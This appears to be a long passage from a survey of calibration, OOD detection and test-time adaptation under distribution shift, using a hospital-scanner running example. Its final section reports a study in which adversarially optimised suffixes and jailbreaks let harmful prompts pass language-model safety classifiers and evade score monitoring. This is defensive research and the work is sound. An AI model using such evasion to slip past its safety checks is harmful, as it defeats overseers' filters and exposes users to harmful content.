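*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) presents a conformal method for text classification that resembles the trust score. For each possible label, it finds the nearest training examples with that label and the nearest with other labels, and uses the ratio of the average distances to the two groups as the nonconformity score. It uses only correctly classified examples as neighbours, but keeps misclassified examples in the calibration set. Removing them would make the calibration examples easier than new inputs, and the conformal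 guarantee would no longer hold.

*DistDNA* (2026) identifies which of 30 candidate language models produced a set of outputs by comparing them with each candidate's known outputs. It uses logistic regression to convert the distance to the nearest candidate, and the relative gap to the second nearest, into a probability that the identification is correct. On eight test settings not used to fit the regression, these probabilities had an average squared error about 19% lower than that of a constant probability. This supports using distance to estimate confidence in an identification, but it doesn't show that the same approach works for a language model's confidence in its own answers.

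### What has to carry over to the target

For DAC, let $c$ be the classifier's original confidence and $s$ the distance. A correction learned on the source will be right on the target if

$$\Pr_P(\hat Y = Y \mid c, s) = \Pr_Q(\hat Y = Y \mid c, s).$$

The classifier has to be right equally often in the source and the target on inputs with the same confidence and the same distance. The geometric methods need this to hold for inputs with the same norms and angles, and trust-score methods need it to hold for inputs with the same ratios of distances.

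Covariate shift does not guarantee this, because different inputs can lie at the same distance. Suppose the new hospital's standard scanners produce brighter images, which moves their scans from a distance of 0.2 to 0.6, but the classifier still classifies 95% of them correctly with 97% confidence. The fitted formula lowers the confidence to 73%, as it would for portable scans, and so widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 2 percentage points to 22. Conversely, if a fault reduces accuracy to 60% without moving the features, the corrected confidence stays at 95%.

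The developer has no data for the left-hand side of the equation when inputs are farther away than anything in the source. A third kind of scan at a distance of 1.0 would get a temperature of 5.66, which turns a 95% confidence into 63%. That temperature comes from extending a straight line beyond the two distances at which the developer had observations. It might be close to correct if the scans show familiar conditions, but the developer can't tell from the source data whether they do.

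In their 2021 work on geometric sensitivity decomposition, Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between average norm and accuracy across clean CIFAR-10 images and 15 kinds of corruption. This is encouraging, but a correction based on the norm alone would still leave large errors for particular shifts. Images with zoom blur had an average norm of 0.35 and those with shot noise 0.34, so such a correction would treat them almost identically, yet the classifier was right on 78.5% of the blurred images and only 59.5% of the noisy ones. The new hospital could tell from unlabelled scans that its norms or distances were unusual, but it would need confirmed diagnoses to find out whether accuracy had fallen by the amount the correction assumed.

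## Graph-based methods and the target data they use

Graph-based methods use the relations between inputs, whereas distance-based corrections treat each input separately. Each data point is a node in the graph, and edges join similar points. A method can then pass a label or a confidence along several edges to inputs that don't directly resemble anything in the source.

In the two-feature scan classifier, healthy scans centre on $(0,0)$ and diseased ones on $(4,0)$. Suppose each reduction in radiation dose moves every scan by $-1$ in the first feature and $+1$ in the second. After three reductions, a typical diseased scan lies at $(1,3)$, which is 3.2 from the centre of the full-dose healthy scans and 4.2 from the centre of the full-dose diseased ones, so its nearest labelled neighbours have the wrong label. But suppose the graph also contains scans from the intermediate doses, at $(3,1)$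 and $(2,2)$, and joins scans less than 1.5 apart. A path of three edges then connects the low-dose scan to the full-dose diseased scans, and no path connects it to the healthy ones.

The intermediate scans don't need diagnoses, but they have to come from the target if every source scan used the full dose. In *Beyond Generalization*, a survey of methods for graph data, Liu and Ding (2024) distinguish generalisation, which has no access to target data, from adaptation, which uses it. Graph-based methods include both kinds.

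### Smoothing over source neighbours

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, build a graph from training data alone. Their method, NeSCal, rests on the idea that a classifier should usually give similar probabilities to inputs with similar features. The steps are:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for a while, so that its features become meaningful.
2. Join each training input to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space, and keep this graph fixed.
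3. Continue training with an added penalty for disagreement between neighbours, and gradually reduce the weight of the penalty.

With $\hat p_i$ for the class probabilities of training input $i$ and $E$ for the set of edges, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\mathrm{JS}(\hat p_i \,\|\, \hat p_j), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(\hat p_i\|\hat p_j) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_i\|m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(\hat p_j\|m),$$

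where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $m$ is the average of $\hat p_i$ and $\hat p_j$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is 0 if the neighbours agree completely and 1 if they put all their probability on different classes. Two neighbours that give the same one of two classes 97% and 80% have a divergence of about 0.06.

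Neighbours can agree and still be wrong, so Horowitz and Gal work out when agreement helps. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in a prediction, $a_i$ the true probability that it is right, and $e_i = c_i - a_i$ the error. If two neighbours have the same predicted class, replacing both confidences with their average reduces the expected sum of their squared errors if and only if

$$(a_i - a_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_i - e_j)^2\bigr],$$

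where the expectation is over repeated training runs. Take two portable scans with confidences of 90% and 70%, each with a 60% chance of a correct prediction. Averaging sets both confidences to 80%, and the summed squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08. With a standard scan at 97% confidence (95% right) and a portable one at 80% (60% right), averaging sets both to 88.5%, and the summed squared error rises from 0.040 to 0.085.

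Even in the favourable case, the predictions for both portable scans remain overconfident by 20 points. Averaging can't remove an error that neighbours share, and shift often causes such errors, because a scanner that makes one scan harder to read probably does the same to similar scans. Horowitz and Gal found the same limit in a synthetic test. When the model was overconfident in some regions of the data and underconfident in others, NeSCal came closer to the true probabilities than the best single temperature, even though they chose that temperature on test data. NeSCal did worse than both the single temperature and ordinary training when the errors all had the same sign.

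On unshifted data, NeSCal achieved a lower negative log-likelihood than ordinary training in all eleven combinations of dataset and network. This score is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true label, so it reflects both accuracy and calibration. The reduction was 9–12% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4% on Tiny-ImageNet and about 1% or less on tables and text. With CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50, NeSCal lowered the score from 0.878 to 0.803, while a version that joined random images instead of neighbours, with the same penalty weight, raised it to 1.039.

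Horowitz and Gal also tested NeSCal under shift, on corrupted images like those used to test DAC. The table gives the expected calibration errors in per cent. Focal loss is a simpler change to training that gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.

| Source | Network | Ordinary training | NeSCal | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
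| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 17.4 | 16.1 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 25.5 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 22.2 | 17.2 | 13.9 |

NeSCal helped in four of the five cases, but its calibration error stayed between 16% and 19%, compared with 2.3% to 4.6% on clean images in the four CIFAR cases. Focal loss was better calibrated on corrupted images every time, though it isn't clearly the better method overall. NeSCal had the highest accuracy of the eight training methods on corrupted images in four of the five cases, and on two clean tabular datasets its calibration errors were 1–2%, compared with about 14% for focal loss.

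These modest gains make sense because the graph contains no corrupted images and the network doesn't use the graph after training, so no information passes from a clear image to a blurred one. Any benefit under shift has to come from better features or less erratic confidence. The effect on OOD detection was also mixed. The softmax score became worse at separating SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with both networks, but better in the other three cases.

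### A graph that contains the shifted inputs

*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) puts the target inputs into the graph. The training data combine labelled source images with an unlabelled mixture of the kind a deployed system collects. In the main experiments, the mixture is 40% source images, 50% covariate-shifted images of the same classes and 10% images of new classes, and the images are not marked by type. Wang and Li aim to classify the shifted images correctly and flag those from new classes.

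Edges depend on augmentation, the random cropping, blurring and recolouring of training images. Let $T(x \mid \bar x)$ be the probability that augmenting an original image $\bar x$ produces $x$. The weight of the edge between two augmented images is

$$w_{xx'} = \eta_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\bigl[T(x\mid\bar x)\,T(x'\mid\bar x)\bigr] + \eta_l \sum_{c}\mathbb{E}_{\bar x,\bar x'\sim c}\bigl[T(x\mid\bar x)\,T(x'\mid\bar x')\bigr].$$

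The $\eta_u$ term covers all images, labelled or not, and is large if $x$ and $x'$ are likely to come from the same original image. The $\eta_l$ term is large if $x$ and $x'$ are likely to come from two labelled original images of the same class $c$.

The weights form an adjacency matrix $A$, with one row and one column for each augmented image. Some images have much larger total weights than others, so Wang and Li normalise the matrix:

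$$\tilde A = D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of row sums. This divides each edge's weight by the square root of the product of its two nodes' total weights. They then approximate $\tilde A$ with a matrix $F$ that has only $k$ columns:

$$\min_F \bigl\|\tilde A - FF^\top\bigr\|_F^2.$$

Each row of $F$ gives one image $k$ coordinates, and images with strong edges between them tend to get similar coordinates. The best $F$ consists of the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $\tilde A$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. The matrix for a real image collection is too large to factorise, so Wang and Li train a neural network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of connected images together and pushes those of other pairs apart. They prove that minimising this loss recovers the same coordinates, up to a scale factor for each image.

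### Angels, tigers and a panda

A five-node example shows when this works. The labelled source data are an angel sketch and a tiger sketch. The unlabelled data add an angel painting and a tiger painting, which are covariate-shifted, and a panda, which belongs to a new class. Wang and Li assign a probability to each of four possible outcomes of an augmentation: $\rho$ for keeping both class and style, $\alpha$ for keeping the class but changing the style, $\beta$ for keeping the style but changing the class, and $\gamma$ for changing both. They assume that $\rho$ is by far the largest and $\gamma$ by far the smallest.

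Suppose $\rho=0.7$, $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0$ for the sketches and paintings. An angel sketch and an angel painting both come from an original angel sketch with probability $0.7\times0.2$, and from an original angel painting with probability $0.2\times0.7$. Summed over originals, the part of their edge weight that doesn't depend on labels is 0.28. The same sum is 0.14 for an angel sketch and a tiger sketch, and 0.04 for a sketch and a painting of different classes. The angel painting is more strongly connected to the angel sketch than to the tiger sketch, so the label can pass from sketch to painting.

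With $\eta_u=5$ and $\eta_l=1$, only the third of the three leading eigenvectors depends on whether $\tfrac98\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The table gives the entries of all three for each node.

| Node | Eigenvector 1 | Eigenvector 2 | Eigenvector 3 if $\tfrac98\alpha>\beta$ | Eigenvector 3 if $\tfrac98\alpha<\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel sketch | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Tiger sketch | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.41 |
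| Angel painting | 0.41 | 0 | −0.41 | 0.58 |
| Tiger painting | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Panda | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If connections within a class are strong enough, eigenvector 3 is negative for angels and positive for tigers, and a classifier trained on the two sketches also classifies both paintings correctly. If connections within a style dominate, eigenvector 3 separates sketches from paintings. The two paintings then have identical coordinates, as do the two sketches, so these three coordinates no longer distinguish angels from tigers even in the source. Without labels, the switch would occur at $\alpha=\beta$, and the labelled sketches move it only slightly.

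The panda has its own coordinate in both cases, so a distance-based detector can flag it even when the classifier can't tell angels from tigers. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ become very small compared with $\rho$, the average squared distance between the panda and the sketches approaches 9.3 in one case and 8.75 in the other. This separation follows from the assumption that the panda has only the weakest edges to everything else. A new class that resembled an old one, such as the mislabelled fish in ImageNet, would have stronger edges and be harder to separate.

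### The comparison with SCONE

Wang and Li test the method with CIFAR-10 as the source, noisy CIFAR-10 images as the covariate shift, and new classes from a different dataset in each test. After the contrastive training, they fine-tune the network on labelled source images. They detect new classes by nearest-neighbour distance, with a threshold that accepts 95% of source images. Their main baseline is SCONE, an earlier method by Bai and colleagues (2023) that trains on the same kind of mixture using constrained optimisation.

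The table shows accuracy on noisy images and the share of new-class images that the detector misses, both in per cent.

| New classes from | Measure | Source-only classifier, nearest neighbours | SCONE | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Accuracy on noisy images | 75.1 | 84.7 | 86.6 |
| SVHN | Missed new classes | 28.9 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
| LSUN-C | Accuracy on noisy images | 75.1 | 84.6 | 85.9 |
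| LSUN-C | Missed new classes | 28.1 | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| Textures | Accuracy on noisy images | 75.1 | 85.6 | 81.4 |
| Textures | Missed new classes | 39.5 | 37.2 | 12.1 |

The paper reports a miss rate lower than SCONE's by an average of "8.34%" over five collections. The unit is percentage points, since the paper gives the fall from 37.15% to 12.05% on Textures as 25.10%. The gaps on three of the collections, including Textures, add up to 44.3 points, but the total for all five is only 41.7 (five times 8.34). SCONE must therefore have missed fewer images on at least one of the other two, Places365 and LSUN-R, and on average across both. SCONE was also more accurate on noisy images in the Textures test, and more accurate on clean images in all three tests, by about 1 to 1.5 points.

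The comparison with SCONE is fair in that both methods train on a mixture. The comparison with the source-only column is not like-for-like, because that column's network was trained without noisy images or new classes, although it uses the same kind of nearest-neighbour score as the spectral method. The spectral method trained on both, with the same type of noise and the same collection of new classes as in the test. For the new hospital, this is like training on its raw archive, with scans of the third kind already in it. The results are strong evidence that such an archive is useful, but they don't show how well the method handles a kind of shift that is missing from the archive.

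A mixture can also reduce accuracy if a method treats all of it as outliers. When Wang and Li used it for outlier exposure in the SVHN test, the detector missed only 0.8% of new-class images, but accuracy on noisy images fell from 75% to 38%. Nine tenths of the supposed outliers belonged to classes the classifier should have recognised.

### Graph neural networks and the calibration slope

In some applications the graph comes with the data. The nodes may be people in a social network or papers that cite one another, and a graph neural network classifies each node using its neighbours' features as well as its own. Shift can then change the edges as well as the features. An important property of the graph is its homophily $h$, the probability that an edge joins two nodes of the same class.

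Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, a single-author preprint, studies a model simple enough to solve exactly. There are two equally common classes. Their features are centred at $+r$ and $-r$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\nu^2$. The network averages the features of a node's $d$ neighbours and applies a linear classifier. For a node of the positive class with many neighbours, the average is roughly Gaussian, with

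$$\text{mean } (2h-1)\,r, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{4h(1-h)\,r^2+\nu^2}{d}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the positive class are twice the observed average, multiplied by the ratio of this mean to this variance. A classifier calibrated on the source has the source's ratio built in, but the true odds on the target depend on the target's ratio. Let $\kappa$ be the target ratio divided by the source ratio. For a prediction with a logit of size $t$,

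$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(t), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

With $r=\nu=1$ and the same number of neighbours, a fall in homophily from 0.90 to 0.75 gives $\kappa\approx0.49$. If $\kappa=0.5$, a prediction with $t=2$ has 88% confidence but 73% accuracy. Dividing every logit by $T=1/\kappa=2$ lowers that confidence to 73% and also corrects the confidence of every other prediction, because $\sigma(t/T)=\sigma(\kappa t)$. The model is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. If homophily drops below one half, $\kappa$ becomes negative and the classifier is wrong more often than right. No positive temperature can correct that, because two-class confidence can't go below 50%.

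The same neighbourhood average implies different class probabilities in the source and the target, so this is not covariate shift. Liu and Ding classify a change in how edges depend on labels as concept shift. Density-ratio weighting would therefore be wrong even with perfect weights. Bahi can correct for the change only because the model specifies how the odds will move.

Most earlier calibrators for graph neural networks do not help with shift. Bahi reviews several that learn a separate temperature for each node from labelled validation data, and all of them assume that the target data follow the same distribution. The theory also implies that separate temperatures do not help if the shift affects all nodes alike. In the scanner example, the shift does not affect all nodes alike, because standard and portable scans need different temperatures.

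### Estimating the slope without labels

The slope $\kappa$ is a single number, so the overall accuracy on the target is enough to determine it. The developer needs only to find the temperature at which average confidence equals that accuracy. Bahi's method, STAC, freezes the trained network, estimates its accuracy on the unlabelled target graph by perturbing the data, and sets the temperature from that estimate. It needs the target graph, but no target labels and no source data apart from one stored threshold. Penso's calibration method for adapted image classifiers also starts by estimating target accuracy.

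The label-free version roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on synthetic shifts but was unreliable on five real graphs. A single temperature set from the true target accuracy restored calibration on all five, and Bahi concludes that estimating accuracy without labels is the remaining obstacle.

This obstacle matters because errors in the accuracy estimate become calibration errors. Suppose every prediction has 88% confidence and the true accuracy is 73%, but the estimate is 80%. STAC would choose $T\approx1.44$ and report 80% confidence, which is 7 points too high. If the estimate were 95%, the correction would make the original overconfidence worse. Setting the temperature from the true accuracy did work, which is encouraging for the theory, especially as the graphs differ greatly in homophily. But the classifier in those tests was a logistic regression on features averaged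 over neighbourhoods, which is close to the linear model in the theory, so deep graph networks may behave differently.

### Weighting nodes to estimate class shares

Importance weighting also works on graphs. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) estimates how common each label is among the target nodes without trying to label each node correctly. The paper's example is estimating the share of people in a social network who hold a certain opinion when the labelled users come from a different part of the network.

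A standard approach corrects the classifier's raw count using its error rates on labelled data. Suppose it labels 50% of target users as supporters of a policy. On the labelled data as a whole, it gives that label to 90% of real supporters and 10% of opponents. The estimated share of supporters, $s$, then solves $0.9s+0.1(1-s)=0.5$, so $s=50\%$. But these error rates may not hold in the new part of the network. Structural importance sampling weights each labelled node $x$ by

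$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m k(x,z_j)}{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x,x_i)},$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_m$ are the unlabelled target nodes, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the labelled ones, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two nodes are, using the structure of the graph. If the weighted rates are 70% and 40%, the equation becomes $0.7s+0.4(1-s)=0.5$, and the estimate falls to 33%.

An earlier version by the same researchers applied the weights to counts of predicted labels. The 2026 version applies them to the whole distribution of predicted probabilities, which holds more information. Damke and Hüllermeier report that the newer version adapts to structural shifts and outperforms standard methods for estimating class shares. Like other density-ratio methods, it assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same, so it would not correct for the change in homophily that STAC is designed for.

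| Method | Target data | Output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSCal | None | A classifier with smoother confidence | Limits on how calibration error spreads between neighbouring training points; none for shifted inputs |
| Spectral method | Unlabelled mixture that includes shifted inputs and new classes | A classifier and a detector | Exact features for the five-node example, from which its classification error and the panda's separation follow |
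| STAC | The unlabelled target graph | One temperature for all nodes | Exact correction in the simplified model if target accuracy is known |
| Structural importance sampling | Unlabelled target nodes | The share of each class, with no labels for individual nodes | Unbiased shares under covariate shift for the earlier, count-based version |

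## Are target samples available at deployment?

The new hospital could supply a batch of unlabelled scans within days. Other deployments can't supply a batch, or supply one that misleads the adaptation method. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, object that calibration methods built for domain adaptation need target data that may not exist when the developer calibrates the model. Supporters of adaptation reply that a deployed model receives target inputs all the time, and these can serve as the sample. How well that works depends on which inputs arrive, in what order, and how soon the model has to produce an output.

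### Why a sample may be missing or unusable

A model has to answer its first target input before it has received a second. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a single-author preprint, Leong (2026) measured how long a shift can go undetected in classifiers that judge whether a prompt sent to a language model is harmful. A monitor that examined the latest 100 scores raised an alarm about 40 prompts after a shift on average. The classifier had already judged those prompts with its old settings. The monitor's window also still held about 60 prompts from before the shift, so a developer who adapted to that window would have fitted mostly old data.

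A sample can also go out of date. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) tested streams of photographs in which the type of damage changed every 512 images. The basic method assumes that all inputs come from one distribution and weights them equally, so these streams required a second version that gradually reduces the weight of old inputs.

Some devices receive target samples but don't have enough memory to adapt a model to them. Two adaptation methods, CoTTA and Surgeon, needed too much memory for Murphy and colleagues to run them on a Raspberry Pi with 8 GB. Privacy can also prevent the use of target samples. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that would release only a summary of its patients' data.

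Familiar and novel inputs often arrive together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies mixed streams in which a change such as bad weather affects both. A density ratio fitted to a batch from such a stream raises the weight of source examples that resemble the novel inputs. At the new hospital, the source scans that looked most like the third kind would gain weight, although their labels contain no information about the condition it shows.

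Users and attackers can choose inputs that defeat monitoring. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that an algorithm had optimised until one classifier scored the prompts as safe. A monitor of that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Twenty-two prompts are few in a window of 100 or 200, but the attack also made their scores look like those of harmless prompts. A target sample collected before an attack would not contain such prompts, and an attacker can change tactics after the developer has adapted.

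Finally, a batch can be too small for the number of features. A linear classifier with $d$ features can separate any $d+1$ points in general position, however they are labeled. The smallest feature vectors in Leong's study have 768 entries, so with 500 prompts, a source/target classifier on those features could separate the two samples perfectly even if they came from the same distribution.

### Using the incoming inputs as the sample

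Test-time adaptation is the adapters' answer to several of these problems. It needs no archive and no source data, because it learns from the inputs as the model classifies them. Tent, the 2020 method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, set the pattern for much of the later work. It changes a network's normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $h$ as

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

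Tent takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from the current batch instead of the training data. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent to lower the average entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c.$$

For two classes, a prediction at 80% confidence has an entropy of 0.50 and one at 97% has an entropy of 0.13, so lowering the entropy means raising the confidence. This helps if the network is usually right and its features only need rescaling. But entropy does not depend on the true label, so a scan that the classifier wrongly labels healthy with 80% confidence may end up labeled healthy with 97% confidence. The scanner network is already overconfident on portable scans, and Tent would tend to make this overconfidence worse.

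NEO avoids gradient descent altogether. It keeps a running mean $\tilde\mu$ of the feature vectors that reach the last layer and subtracts it from each new one. For batch $B_i$ and a last layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$,

$$\tilde\mu_i = \frac{i-1}{i}\,\tilde\mu_{i-1} + \frac1i\,\mathrm{mean}\bigl(h(B_i)\bigr), \qquad z = W\bigl(h(x)-\tilde\mu_i\bigr) + b.$$

The justification is neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network fits its training data. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means spread out symmetrically. With cross-entropy loss, regularisation and equally common classes, theory predicts that the mean of all the source features is zero. A nonzero mean in the target features then measures the shift, and subtracting it removes the shift without any source data.

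Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, but the correction comes close to what the theory predicts. Murphy and colleagues compared the features of clean ImageNet images with those of the same images under heavy noise. The average cosine similarity was −0.44 before the correction and 0.49 after it. Subtracting the true difference between the two centres, which requires the clean images, gave 0.51.

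In the two-feature scan classifier, suppose the first feature is scaled so that the decision boundary is at zero, healthy scans centre on −2 and diseased scans on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A new machine adds 3 to this feature in every scan. Healthy scans now centre on 1, and the classifier labels only 16% of them correctly. If the two classes are equally common, the running mean of the new scans settles at 3, and subtracting it restores the original accuracy of 97.7%.

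The main tests used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs. The methods adapted to 512 images per corruption, and the table gives their average percentage accuracy on those same images.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent | Best other method | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 39.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| ViT-Base | 55.6 | 56.3 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| ViT-Large | 61.1 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
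| ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

The abstract attributes the rise in accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2% to a single batch of 64 images, but the results table lists the same figures for batches of 512. Nearly half of the total gain came from one corruption, reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The average gain over the other 14 corruptions was 2.0 points.

After adapting to 512 images, ViT-Base classified about 57% of the remaining images correctly, whether the 512 had arrived one at a time or in batches of up to 64. Without adaptation, when the running mean stayed at zero, accuracy was 53.3%. Adapting to a single image raised accuracy on other images by 1.5 points, and adapting to more than 64 added little. NEO also improved or matched the calibration error in 9 of 12 combinations of network and dataset.

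On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, NEO raised accuracy by only two points, compared with more than eight for Tent. But NEO improved accuracy on every corruption, while Tent reduced it on five. On images with Gaussian noise, for example, Tent lowered accuracy from 21.0% to 14.0%.

### Small, ordered and mixed streams

NEO's results for small batches come from images classified after it had adapted to others, so they don't show what happens to the first input. NEO updates the mean before subtracting it, so if the first input arrives alone, the mean equals that input's own feature vector. The difference is zero, and the last layer returns its biases whatever the input was. The new hospital would get the same answer for its first scan whether the patient was healthy or not. A developer could leave the first few inputs uncorrected, but those inputs would not benefit from adaptation.

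The order of the inputs matters for a similar reason. If every input so far belongs to one class, subtracting their mean moves that class to the origin, so the prediction for a typical member depends only on the biases. Murphy and colleagues report that adapting to 50 images from one class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by over three points. This is good evidence that much of the shift is common to all classes, but the result excludes the class used for adaptation, which is the one that would suffer.

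Hospitals don't see equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients either. Suppose 90% of scans are healthy and nothing else has changed. The mean of the first feature is then

$$0.9\times(-2) + 0.1\times 2 = -1.6.$$

Subtracting it moves healthy scans from −2 to −0.4 and lowers accuracy on them from 97.7% to 65.5%, because NEO treats a difference in class frequencies as a shift in the scans. A classifier with 1,000 classes should be less vulnerable, because no single class dominates a typical batch.

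If a stream mixes scans from both machines, the correction is wrong for both. Suppose the classes are equally common but only half of the scans come from the new machine. The mean is 1.5, so the correction shifts every scan back by 1.5, which is half of what the new machine added. Accuracy on the new machine's healthy scans rises from 16% to 69%, but accuracy on the old machine's diseased scans falls from 97.7% to 69%. Average accuracy improves, but the hospital misses more cases of disease than it did before the correction.

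Methods that update a network by gradient descent can fail more severely, because each update changes the network that the next one starts from. If Tent makes a wrong prediction more confident, that change carries over into later updates. The estimates of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a batch with few images, or images of only one class, also reflect those images more than the target distribution. Murphy and colleagues note that earlier studies recorded accuracy close to zero after such failures. To avoid these failures, Murphy and colleagues had to replace some competitors' default settings, which suggests that a developer without target labels could easily choose settings that break the network and not notice.

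The version of NEO that gives older inputs less weight handles change better. It replaces the equal weights with an exponential moving average, whose rate the developer must choose. On streams that went through all 15 corruptions in random order, it beat CoTTA but not Surgeon, and it used far less computation than either. With a faster rate, the mean follows changes sooner but depends on fewer inputs, so a run of similar scans affects it more.

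### Tracking familiar and novel inputs together

Re-centring treats every input as one that the model should classify. DART, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses the stream to separate familiar inputs from novel ones. It keeps two average feature vectors, or prototypes, in each of several layers: $p_I$ for familiar inputs and $p_O$ for novel ones. The steps are:

1. Split the first batch into two groups by softmax confidence, and average the features of each group to obtain the prototypes.
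2. In each later batch, find every input's distances $d_I$ and $d_O$ to the two prototypes and compute the score $1 - d_I/(d_I+d_O)$.
3. Split the batch again, this time by score, and drop inputs that lie unusually far from their assigned prototype.
4. Average the remaining features in each group and move the old prototypes part of the way towards these averages.
5. Average the scores over the layers to get the final score.

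An input three times as far from the novel prototype as from the familiar one scores 0.75. Both prototypes shift as new inputs arrive, so the comparison can remain useful when bad weather changes all the features. The method sometimes assigns the groups the wrong way round, so every few batches it compares the prototypes with inputs of high softmax confidence and swaps the two prototypes if necessary.

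The tests applied the same 15 corruptions to both the familiar and the novel images. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, over five collections of novel images, with a RegNet trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | Uses training data | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| ODIN | No | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | 75.9 | 37.8 |
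| Mahalanobis, one layer | Yes | 80.6 | 26.3 |
| OODD | Yes | 86.9 | 73.7 |
| DART | No | 96.1 | 89.1 |

The eleven detectors that used training data had an average AUROC of about 50% on corrupted images, no better than chance, and several were far below that. The Mahalanobis detector, with an AUROC of 26%, usually rated corrupted novel images as more familiar than corrupted ImageNet photographs. Reversing its score would raise the AUROC to 74%, but a developer wouldn't know to reverse it without labelled target images.

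These results weaken the claim that a detector fitted on source data needs no information about the target. A reference point from clean images can become useless or even misleading when a shift affects every input. However, the experiment's setup favours DART, because half of each batch was novel and both prototypes therefore had plenty of inputs to average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilise the prototypes, although they report reliable tracking with 1% novel inputs once a separate procedure has initialised the prototypes.

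DART also depends on the novel inputs being somewhat alike. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC stayed above 91% when two collections of novel images were mixed, but fell to 68% when all five were mixed. On corrupted ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, DART reached only 66.6%, barely above the best competitor. With CIFAR-100 as the source, OODD had a higher AUROC than DART on corrupted images (83.6% compared with 77.7%). Like DART, OODD updates itself from the stream, but it keeps a fixed record of familiar features from the training set.

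DART's thresholding rule always divides a batch into two groups, even if the batch contains nothing novel. At the new hospital, the clearest division might be between standard and portable scans. DART could then flag the portable scans as novel and leave the third kind with whichever prototype it resembled.

### A study of deployed safety classifiers

Leong tested monitoring and adaptation on four safety classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation were small networks with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma were language models with eight billion and nine billion parameters, respectively. Each simulated stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shift were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in mixed language, harmful text inside long conversations, jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with adversarial suffixes.

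The monitor is a batch test on the classifier's scores. It compares the latest $w$ scores with a fixed reference set by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D_w = \sup_s\,\bigl|\hat F_w(s) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)\bigr|,$$

which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In 800 runs it always raised an alarm eventually. By a stricter standard, which required no alarm before the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift, it succeeded in 86.8% of runs. With $w=100$ or 200, average delays ranged from 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on mixed language.

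After an alarm, the system applied weighted conformal prediction. A source/target classifier estimated the density ratios from the safety classifier's features, and the system kept every weight between 0.1 and 10. The table shows coverage in per cent without and with the weights, where the intended level was 90%.

| Classifier | Before the shift | Jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Adversarial suffixes |
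|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0 | 82.5 → 98.5 | 39.5 → 78.5 | 58.5 → 60.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0 | 79.0 → 81.0 | 36.5 → 37.0 | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Llama Guard | 89.0 | 54.0 → 56.0 | 17.5 → 19.0 | 63.0 → 73.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5 | 69.0 → 76.5 | 19.0 → 19.5 | 47.0 → 53.0 |

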